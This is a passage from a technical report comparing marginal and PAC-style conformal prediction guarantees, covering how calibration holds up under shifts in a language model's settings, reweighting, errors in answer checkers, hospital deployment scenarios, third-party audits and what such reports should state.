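The theorem for the PAC variant has the same form as the ordinary PAC guarantee, so it concerns average coverage over all new questions. Ye and colleagues call this "PAC conditional coverage", but it conditions only on the calibration set. A system that covers 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones would satisfy it at a 90% target. Their guarantee for groups is a separate theorem that holds only on average over calibration sets. Neither theorem guarantees the coverage of each group for one fixed system.

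The proof of the PAC theorem also has a gap. The PAC variant adds a penalty that pulls the regression coefficients, and with them the thresholds, towards zero, to make the thresholds less sensitive to any single calibration question. But the proof uses the average coverage from the theorem for regression without a penalty. Lower thresholds cover fewer questions, and a heavy enough penalty would leave almost every set empty while making the calculated safety margin smaller. The simulation also used δ = 0.90, which by the theorem's definition would guarantee the stated coverage for only 10% of calibration sets.

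### How far individual questions can fall below the average

An average guarantee does limit how many questions can have very low coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives such limits without assumptions about the data distribution. Colombo uses δ for a share of questions, but this report uses η because δ already stands for a share of calibration sets.

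The simplest lower bound on coverage for individual questions comes from applying Markov's inequality to questions instead of calibration sets. If the average miss rate is at most α, then at least a share 1−η of questions have coverage of at least 1 − α/η. With a 90% target and η = 0.2, at least 80% of questions have coverage of 50% or more. The average alone can't give a better bound, because coverage also averages about 90% when it is 100% on four fifths of questions and just under 50% on the rest. With the same target and η of 0.1 or less, the bound is zero or negative, so a system with 90% average coverage could have zero coverage on a tenth of the questions.

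Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance V of coverage between questions. It gives a limit of

1 − α − √( V(1−η)/η ).

In the 80/20 example, V is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256. With η just below 0.2, so that the statement has to include some hard questions, the limit is about 58%, which is exactly the coverage on hard questions. A developer who doesn't know V has to assume its largest possible value, α(1−α) = 0.09, and the limit drops to 30%. That is worse than Markov's 50%, and by the same algebra, the limit using the largest V never beats Markov's when either is above zero.

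The useful version therefore depends on estimating V. Colombo estimates it from how often the system covered the nearest neighbours of each test point. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, split conformal prediction with a 95% target had an estimated variance of 0.007. Ignoring estimation error and random variation in the calibration set, this means coverage is at least 78% for at least 80% of images, compared with 75% from Markov's inequality. But each estimate averages only about eight outcomes, each either covered or not, which would produce a variance of about 0.006 even if every image had the same coverage. Colombo acknowledges that no finite sample can guarantee a limit on the estimation error without further assumptions.

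These limits can also apply to a single deployed system. If it has a 90% PAC guarantee, Markov's inequality gives the 50% figure unless the calibration was unlucky. But the result does not show which questions have low coverage.

### Changing the model's settings after calibration

Operators often change how they run a model without retraining it. They may quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, or change the temperature, which controls how strongly the model's probabilities favour the top answer. Either change can alter the scores even when the questions stay the same.

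Suppose the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.10, and the model gives a wrong option 0.80 and the correct one 0.20. The set then includes both. Halving the temperature squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the correct option falls to 0.06 and drops out of the set.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how changing a model's settings after calibration affects coverage. They tested eight small models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, in twelve settings that combined three numerical formats (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. The table shows average coverage at a 90% target when the deployed model used the 4-bit format and a temperature of 0.5. Pooled calibration combines data from all twelve settings.

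| Benchmark | Matching calibration | Mean of 11 other settings | Worst of 11 other settings | Pooled calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

On a fourth benchmark, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Mean coverage under mismatched settings also varied by model, from 79.5% to 94.6% on DBpedia-14, a text classification task.

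The 63.9% figure comes from a particularly unfavourable deployment. Nine of the eleven mismatched calibration settings use a higher temperature than the deployed model, and lowering the temperature after calibration tends to push correct answers that the model is less likely to give out of the set. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four deployment temperatures with the 4-bit format, mean coverage on MMLU-Pro under mismatched settings was 84.2%. They conclude that a change in either temperature or format is enough to cause a shortfall. But each comparison fixed only the format or the temperature of the deployed model, and the calibration settings still varied in both, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of quantisation.

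### Why a small δ does not help

δ accounts for the chance of drawing an unlucky set of calibration questions, assuming that future scores follow the same distribution as the calibration scores. A change of settings shifts future scores whichever calibration set was drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) expresses the effect as a function h applied to the Beta distribution of realised coverage. A calibration set that would have given coverage u now gives h(u), where h depends on the old and new score distributions but not on the number of calibration questions.

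In one example, the scores are the absolute values of normally distributed errors, and future errors are 10% larger than those in the calibration data. At a 90% target, this lowers coverage by about three percentage points. A system would need 93.0% coverage before the change to still have 90% after it.

With a 90% target, δ = 0.05 and 100 calibration questions, the PAC threshold gives mean coverage of 95.0% before the change, and the change raises the chance that coverage falls below 90% from 2.4% to about 16%. With 10,000 questions, mean coverage before the change is only 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so after the change almost every calibration set leads to a shortfall. Lowering δ to 0.001 would raise mean coverage only to about 90.9%. More calibration data brings the PAC threshold's mean coverage closer to the target, which leaves less margin for changes the calculation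 did not include.

### Calibrating for several settings

If the operator knows the new setting, the best remedy is to rerun the calibration questions with it and compute a new threshold. This requires no new labels for multiple-choice questions, but a system that samples free text will produce new answers that a person or a program has to check.

When the setting may vary or is unknown, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each one and using the highest threshold. This gives marginal coverage of at least 90% under every setting on the list. A PAC version would take the highest of the binomial thresholds. For one fixed setting, δ needs no correction, because the highest threshold is at least as high as the threshold for that setting. An operator who wants all twelve settings to meet the target simultaneously can divide δ by twelve.

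The second remedy uses the model's output to narrow down the possible settings. For each new question, it computes how large the set would be under each setting's threshold, uses these sizes to rule out implausible settings, and takes the highest threshold among the rest. By default, it reserves half of the permitted 10% miss rate for cases where it rules out the true setting, which leaves 5% for missing the correct answer. The sets can therefore be even larger than with the first method. The guarantee is also weaker, because it averages over settings and requires them to occur in the same proportions as in the calibration data.

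Both remedies restored the target coverage for nearly all models and benchmarks, but they made the sets larger. Neither remedy protects against a setting the developer did not include.

### Weighting when the mix of questions changes

In the 80/20 example, if hard questions become half of the total, coverage with the old threshold falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 78%. The developer can correct this by weighting each calibration score by its question type's new share divided by its old share, which is 2.5 for hard questions and 0.625 for easy ones. The weighted threshold restores a marginal guarantee of 90% for the new mix, but coverage can still differ between easy and hard questions.

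Reweighting the calibration data to match a new mix of questions requires that only the mix has changed. For any given question, the correct answer's score must have the same distribution as before, which rules out a new temperature or model. The developer must also know the weights, and every kind of future question must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data.

Weighting alone does not give a PAC guarantee. As with the ordinary marginal rule, realised coverage falls short for about half of all calibration sets when they are large, and weighting usually makes it more variable because a few heavily weighted questions can dominate. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, calculates how much stricter the threshold has to be. If no weight exceeds B, the realised miss rate is, with probability at least 1−δ,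 at most

α + B · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This is the Hoeffding margin from ordinary calibration multiplied by B. With a 95% target, δ = 0.05 and weights up to 4, this margin requires about 9,600 calibration questions to give a finite threshold. A variance-based bound needs about 1,100.

Pournaderi's main improvement applies when large weights are rare. Suppose a group makes up 0.05% of calibration questions but about 1% of future ones. Its questions get a weight of 21, and all others about 0.99. An earlier PAC method by Park and colleagues keeps each calibration question with a probability proportional to its weight, and would discard about 95% of them here. Pournaderi's bound uses every question. Its main term depends on the average weight among the 5% of future questions with the largest weights, which is 5.2, compared with a maximum weight of 21. With 10,000 calibration questions, the developer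 must raise the nominal coverage from 95% to about 96.2% for a PAC guarantee. A variance-based bound that uses only the maximum weight would require about 98.6%.

The certificate still concerns overall coverage. Only about five of the 10,000 calibration questions come from the rare group, too few to estimate coverage within it reliably.

Developers usually have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. Errors in the weights can lower coverage, and adding calibration questions does not remove this loss. In Pournaderi's experiments, which did not involve language models, logistic regression worked well when its assumptions were correct. A more flexible estimate with only five features was not accurate enough to give a useful guarantee.

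### Errors in the answer check

Errors in the answer check also affect both guarantees. Suppose a system has 90% coverage according to its check, but for 5% of all questions the only accepted answer in the set is wrong. If the check never rejects a correct answer, true coverage is 85%. More calibration questions or a smaller δ would not fix this, because the calibration data contain the same kind of error.

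In the medical experiment, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge whether a reference answer supported each claim. GPT-3.5-Turbo had also written the answers being tested, and another language model had written some of the reference answers. The guarantee therefore concerns agreement with these references as judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which can count a true claim as an error if the reference omits it or pass a false claim that also appears in the reference.

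Errors in the check can also undo the benefit of group calibration. If measured coverage is 90% for both common and rare topics, but the check wrongly counts 2% of questions on common topics and 15% of those on rare topics as covered, true coverage is 88% for common topics and 75% for rare ones.

A developer can allow for these errors by having experts review a random sample of questions not used in calibration. Suppose the sample has 200 questions and the experts find four that the check wrongly counted as covered. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the rate of such errors is 4.5%. Combined with a PAC guarantee of 90% coverage at δ = 0.05, this gives true coverage of at least 85.5% with at least 90% confidence, since each of the two bounds may fail with probability 5%.

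## Which guarantee suits which use

The right guarantee for a system depends on how harm grows with its miss rate. If every miss does the same damage, expected harm is proportional to the average miss rate, which the marginal guarantee bounds. If a miss rate above a fixed threshold brings an extra loss, such as a cancelled contract, the developer also needs to know how likely this particular system is to exceed that threshold. A PAC guarantee bounds that probability by δ.

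### Harm per miss and harm past a limit

Suppose harm is proportional to the number of misses, and one miss is as bad for a clinic as having a doctor read 50 extra candidate answers. Raising the threshold is then worthwhile as long as more than one in 50 of the candidates it adds is correct. This comparison determines the best threshold, which doesn't depend on δ. A clinic that considers misses worse than this can lower α.

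If the clinic also pays a penalty when its realised miss rate exceeds 10%, the expected penalty is its size multiplied by the probability of exceeding 10%. Two calibration procedures with the same average miss rate can differ greatly in that probability, so the clinic can no longer choose between them on the average alone.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) treats this second case as minimising the expected set size subject to a PAC constraint on coverage. Raising an ordinary threshold never makes the sets smaller, so the solution is the lowest threshold that satisfies the constraint. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) reaches the same threshold through a marginal rule with a smaller α. A developer who asked for that smaller α would get the same system, but would not know what it guaranteed about the 10% limit.

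The distinction carries over to decisions based on the sets. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that a risk-averse user does best by choosing the action whose worst outcome over the set is least bad. If the set contains two diagnoses, for example, a doctor would choose the treatment that works tolerably for both. As *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) explains, the outcome is at least as good as the chosen action's worst case whenever the set contains the truth. Marginal coverage gives this assurance only as an average over calibration sets, while a PAC guarantee applies it to the deployed system unless the calibration was unlucky.

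### A thousand hospitals

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same kind of system, and each calibrates it on 100 of its own questions with α = 0.1. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes the PAC guarantee as a statement about repetitions of an experiment, and here each hospital's calibration is an actual repetition.

The table shows how the average miss rate and the expected number of hospitals above each of two limits vary with the number of calibration misses the rule allows. These figures hold even if the hospitals have different patients, because the distribution of realised coverage depends only on the number of questions and the threshold's rank.

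| Calibration misses allowed | Average miss rate | Hospitals above 10% | Hospitals above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (marginal rule) | 9.9% | 451 | 55 |
| 8 | 8.9% | 321 | 27 |
| 7 | 7.9% | 206 | 12 |
| 6 | 6.9% | 117 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 58 | 2 |
| 4 (PAC rule, δ = 0.05) | 5.0% | 24 | fewer than 1 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 8 | fewer than 1 |

If each hospital asks 1,000 questions a year, the network can expect about 99,000 misses under the marginal rule. Hospitals with more misses than expected will largely offset those with fewer, so the total will very probably be between 97,000 and 101,000. An operator who cares only about this total has little use for δ, and can lower α if 99,000 is too many.

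The operator needs the PAC rule if each hospital has to meet the 10% limit separately. Even then, about 24 of the 1,000 hospitals will exceed it. To promise with 95% confidence that all of them comply, the operator could divide δ by 1,000, but the rule would then allow no calibration misses. The average miss rate would fall to 1%, and the sets would be larger.

Pooling the calibration questions would require much less extra coverage. With 100,000 questions and one shared threshold, the PAC rule gives mean coverage of about 90.2%. But this works only if all the hospitals' questions come from the same distribution. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five kidney disease models with a 90% target covered 80% to 98% of test patients from the original dataset, but only 21% to 25% of patients from another cohort.

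A single hospital has only one calibration set, so lower miss rates elsewhere in the network do not help it. Under the marginal rule, its miss rate has a 45% chance of exceeding 10%. Its calibration data won't reveal whether this has happened, because any calibration set with distinct scores shows exactly nine misses. The PAC rule therefore suits a hospital with a strict 10% limit. Without such a limit, a hospital can weigh the harm from misses against the burden of longer lists, as in the example of the doctor's reading time.

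Inspectors may also count misses over a short period. In Zwart's simulations with 100 calibration points and 100 later ones, the ordinary 90% rule missed more than 10% of the later points in 41% of trials. The rule that allows four misses would miss more than 10% of them about 5% of the time, roughly twice the chance that its long-run miss rate exceeds 10%.

### The medical case against marginal guarantees

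Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (December 2025) that the marginal guarantee does not match how clinics work. The guarantee averages over many fresh calibration sets, whereas a clinic calibrates once and then uses the system on patient after patient. They consider frequent recalibration infeasible for clinics. They also worry that the guarantee encourages clinicians to use calibration sets that are too small, because it holds for sets of any size.

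Researchers trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon, then calibrated it many times with a 90% target. With 10 calibration images, average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. The Beta distribution predicts 19.7% (0.85¹⁰) for 10 images, 11% for 50 and about 1.5% for 200.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, give a more general argument for considering only the calibration set at hand. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who wrote that an astronaut leaving for Mars would want to know the chance that their own spacecraft will keep working, rather than the average life of an imaginary population of similar spacecraft.

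The hospital example supports the critique's central point. Under the marginal rule, 451 hospitals exceed the limit, and their average miss rate is 12.5% of questions. Patients at such a hospital face the higher rate until the hospital recalibrates, and lower rates at other hospitals don't help them.

A guarantee for a single calibration set can be meaningful without a very large set. A hospital with 100 calibration questions can guarantee 90% coverage at 95% confidence by using a stricter threshold, and 29 questions are enough if it allows no misses among them. Kladny and colleagues say that such guarantees become meaningful only when the set is very large, but they apply the PAC formula to the unmodified rule for 90% marginal coverage. At 95% confidence, that rule guarantees coverage of only 74% with 10 calibration images, 83% with 50 and 86% with 200. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge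 that their arguments do not generally hold for PAC prediction sets or Learn then Test.

### The case against paying for rare draws

The argument against PAC rules is that they burden every user with protection that only a few need. Wang and colleagues, who developed LEC, call high-probability bounds "overly conservative". At one setting, their rule accepted 9.5 percentage points more of a model's correct answers than a rule with an exact bound. In the hospital network, the PAC rule lengthens the lists at all 1,000 hospitals, although 549 would have met the limit under the marginal rule.

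The PAC rule prevents about 49,500 misses per million questions. If one in 15 of the added candidates is correct, doctors have to read about 740,000 more candidates to prevent those misses. That may be worthwhile, but the operator could also have reduced misses in exchange for more reading by lowering α.

The argument is weaker in its claim that unlucky draws are rare. Under the marginal rule, a hospital has a nearly even chance of exceeding a 10% miss rate. Exceeding it by a wide margin is fairly rare, as only 55 hospitals miss more than 15%. If a miss rate of 12% does little more harm than one of 10%, a hospital could set the PAC limit at 15%, which allows only one fewer calibration miss than the marginal rule. The choice of limit therefore affects how strict the rule is more than the decision to have a PAC guarantee does.

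Loose bounds also exaggerate how much larger the sets must be for a PAC guarantee. Snell and Griffiths compared three methods on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that each show several kinds of object. They measured loss as the share of a photograph's objects missing from the prediction set, and used 10,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each.

| Method | Splits above the risk limit | Average set size |
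|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control (marginal) | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Hoeffding bound (PAC) | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Snell and Griffiths, 95% confidence | 5.11% | 3.04 |

The Hoeffding bound made the sets 22% larger than the marginal method did, while the tighter method made them 4% larger. The tighter method computes a probability distribution for the expected loss, given the calibration losses. For hit-or-miss losses, this is the Beta distribution of the realised miss rate, and the method reduces to the exact binomial rule. For graded losses, the method's proof is Bayesian, so the 5.11% is evidence that it behaves like a PAC rule here but doesn't prove that it always does.

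### Shared thresholds and frequent recalibration

An online service may calibrate once and apply the threshold to millions of users. Coverage for all of them then depends on the same random calibration sample, so the error from that sample doesn't average out as it does across hospitals. With 1,000 calibration questions, one standard deviation of realised coverage is about 9,500 misses per million questions. A company that has promised its users at least 90% coverage therefore needs the PAC rule.

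Frequent recalibration makes the marginal guarantee more useful. Suppose a hospital calibrates every month on 100 new questions for ten years, and asks the same number of questions each month. Its miss rate over the decade would have a 90% chance of being between about 9.5% and 10.3%, compared with 5.5% to 15.2% after a single calibration. But the miss rate in any one month still has a 45% chance of exceeding 10%, so keeping each month's rate under a limit would require the PAC rule.

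*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), by founders of the method, concentrates on a rule that receives the correct answer after each prediction and then updates. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if full conformal prediction is updated this way on exchangeable data, its errors at different steps are independent, even though each prediction reuses the earlier data. The share of errors in one long sequence therefore settles at or below α.

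Hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis weeks later, or only for some patients. According to *On-line predictive linear regression*, the error rate still converges to its target when the true answers arrive late or for only a small fraction of cases, though the errors are no longer independent. Recalibration is easier for a language model that writes code, because a test suite can check new answers automatically.

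### Comparing models in research

Researchers who compare models usually want results that do not depend on one lucky or unlucky split. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, repeats each experiment 100 times and reports the mean error and cost savings. The marginal rule suits such comparisons because nobody will deploy any one of the calibrated systems. The comparison should use the same rule and α for every model.

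If two models' sets are calibrated under different guarantees, a difference in set size caused by the guarantees can look like a difference between the models. Zwart calibrated toxicity predictions for 12 laboratory tests, with two possible labels and α and δ both set to 0.1. The average set had 1.41 labels under the marginal rule, 1.54 under the exact PAC rule and 1.78 under a looser PAC bound.

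Mean coverage cannot confirm a PAC guarantee, but it can sometimes be evidence that one fails. Wu and colleagues report mean coverage of 80.1% for their PAC method over 50 splits of a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, with α and δ both at 0.2. With about 77 calibration patients, a correct binomial rule would allow 11 misses and give mean coverage of about 84.6%. The reported figure is about five standard errors lower, so the method as they ran it probably did not meet its stated guarantee.

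### Very small and very large calibration sets

A hospital with ten calibration questions has too few for a PAC guarantee of 90% coverage at δ = 0.05. It could use the marginal rule and state a minimum coverage of 74% at the same δ, or collect 19 more questions before promising 90%.

A PAC rule can also be very cautious when data are scarce. In a simulation by Snell and Griffiths with ten calibration points and a risk limit of 40%, conformal risk control exceeded the limit in 21% of trials. Their 95% rule exceeded it in only 0.11%, but its average risk was 18%, less than half the limit.

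With 10,000 calibration questions, the two rules give almost identical systems, and coverage under the marginal rule would rarely fall short by more than half a percentage point. But if a contract sets the error limit at exactly 10%, the marginal rule still has nearly an even chance of exceeding it, so the PAC rule is worth using even though it is slightly more conservative. With this much data, a difference between the calibration questions and those asked in use is a bigger danger than an unlucky calibration sample.

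### Certification by an outside party

An outside certifier doesn't have to rely on the developer's calibration. Zwart recommends freezing the system, then testing it on an audit set that wasn't used to choose the threshold. If the questions are independent, the number of misses in the audit follows a binomial distribution, so the certifier can apply the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Suppose a certifier tests a system on 300 new questions and wants 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 10%. The system passes if it misses no more than 21. A system with a true miss rate of 5%, typical of the PAC rule in the hospital example, would pass about 95% of the time. One with a true miss rate of 9.9%, the marginal rule's average, would pass only about 5% of the time even though it meets the limit. A developer who expects such an audit therefore needs a true miss rate somewhat below the limit.

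This test applies to one fixed system. A vendor may instead claim that the buyer can configure a product to meet a standard. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) analyses claims that some rule on a list agreed in advance lets the system answer at least a share κ of inputs, with errors in at most a share α of its answers. Showing that one rule fails does not refute such a claim, because another rule on the list may meet the standard.

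The auditor can use an intersection–union test, which works as follows:

1. For each rule, compute an upper confidence bound on the share of inputs it accepts and a lower confidence bound on the error rate among its accepted answers.
2. Count the rule as refuted if the first bound is below κ or the second is above α.
3. Reject the vendor's claim only if every rule is refuted.

The test needs no correction for the number of rules. If the claim is true, at least one rule satisfies it, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only by wrongly refuting that rule. Learn then Test needs a correction because its user deploys a rule that passed, and each bad rule adds a chance of a false pass.

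However, a longer menu makes a false claim harder to refute. Suppose a model is wrong on 14% of inputs regardless of its confidence score, and the vendor claims that some rule on the menu can answer half the inputs with at most 10% errors. No rule can do this, but in a small audit sample, some stretches of the score range will contain few errors by chance. A menu that lets the vendor combine several stretches is likely to include a rule that appears to meet the claim, and the auditor can't reject the claim until the sample is large enough to refute that rule too.

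For rules that accept up to K separate intervals of the score range, Cieślak and Czyżewski prove that the number of audit questions needed grows roughly as

K(1−κ) / (κγ²),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is a margin by which the claim is false. Every rule on the menu that answers at least a share κ−γ of inputs has an error rate of at least α+γ. The result applies to large menus and small margins, and no valid audit can do much better against all such false claims.

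Doubling the number of intervals roughly doubles the data needed, and halving the margin quadruples it. A higher κ reduces the extra data that the menu requires, because rules that must answer 90% of inputs can differ only in which 10% they leave unanswered. In simulations with four intervals, this extra data fell by a factor of 4.4 when κ rose from 50% to 90%, and by a factor of 7.7 when it rose to 95%.

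Cieślak and Czyżewski also examined three AI judges that score answers about images, each with six possible confidence cut-offs. In every split of the data, they found error limits that all six cut-offs failed, even though a mixture of populations that each have a passing cut-off would produce the same overall frequencies. The range of such limits was about five percentage points wide for all three judges, but for one of them it shrank to a third of a percentage point on a dataset with several human raters per item. These experiments show that overall frequencies in real data can be insufficient to reveal that every cut-off fails, but they do not measure how large an audit would have to be.

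A buyer can avoid having to account for a whole menu of rules by requiring the vendor to name one rule before the audit. If the vendor refuses and the audit fails to refute the claim, the buyer still has no certified rule.

### Choosing δ

A developer can set δ based on how much harm exceeding the limit would do, though many papers use 0.05 by convention. In the hospital table, each time the developer allows one fewer miss, average coverage rises by about one percentage point. The first reduction, from nine misses to eight, lowers the chance of exceeding the 10% limit by 13 points. Going from five to four lowers it by 3.4 points, and going from four to three lowers it by 1.6.

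Suppose exceeding the limit costs a hospital $500,000, and lowering the number of allowed misses by one costs $10,000 in extra reading time, after subtracting the value of the misses this prevents. Going from five to four saves about $16,900 in expected penalties, which is more than it costs, but going from four to three saves only about $7,900. The hospital should therefore allow four misses, which leaves a 2.4% chance of exceeding the limit. If the penalty were $100,000, it should allow seven, with a 21% chance of exceeding the limit.

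Each recalibration adds another chance of exceeding the target miss rate. A hospital that recalibrates every month for five years under the four-miss rule has a 76% chance of a miss rate above 10% in at least one month. If it would lose the contract over a single such month, it needs a much smaller δ for each calibration.

Making δ far smaller than the other risks achieves little. If a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that future questions will differ seriously from the calibration questions, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the total risk only from about 6% to 5%. Monitoring would be a better use of resources. The developer should also fix α and δ before looking at the calibration results, since choosing them afterwards to get attractive sets would be tuning on the same data.

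### What to report

Kladny and colleagues call for reporting standards that make clear what users can expect from a deployed system. A report should include at least:

- n, the number of calibration questions, with their source and whether they were independent.
- α, and δ if there is one. If the guarantee is marginal, the report should say so.
- What was random: the calibration set, the new question, the model's sampled answers, or repeated answers to one fixed prompt.
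- The check for correctness, with an estimate of how often it accepts wrong answers.

For example, a hospital using the PAC rule could write, "We calibrated this system once, on 100 independent questions from our own patients. With 95% confidence over the choice of those questions, its list will include the diagnosis later confirmed by a specialist for at least 90% of future questions from the same source." If it used the marginal rule, it could write that coverage is at least 90% on average over possible calibration sets, and that this system covers at least 84.8% of future questions with 95% confidence.

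The report should also include set size and the error rate for single answers. In one of the toxicity tests, Zwart's system covered about 92% of the compounds in the audit set. It gave a single label to 77% of the compounds, and about one in ten of those labels was wrong. A user who acts only on single answers would therefore face a higher error rate than the roughly 8% that the coverage figure suggests.
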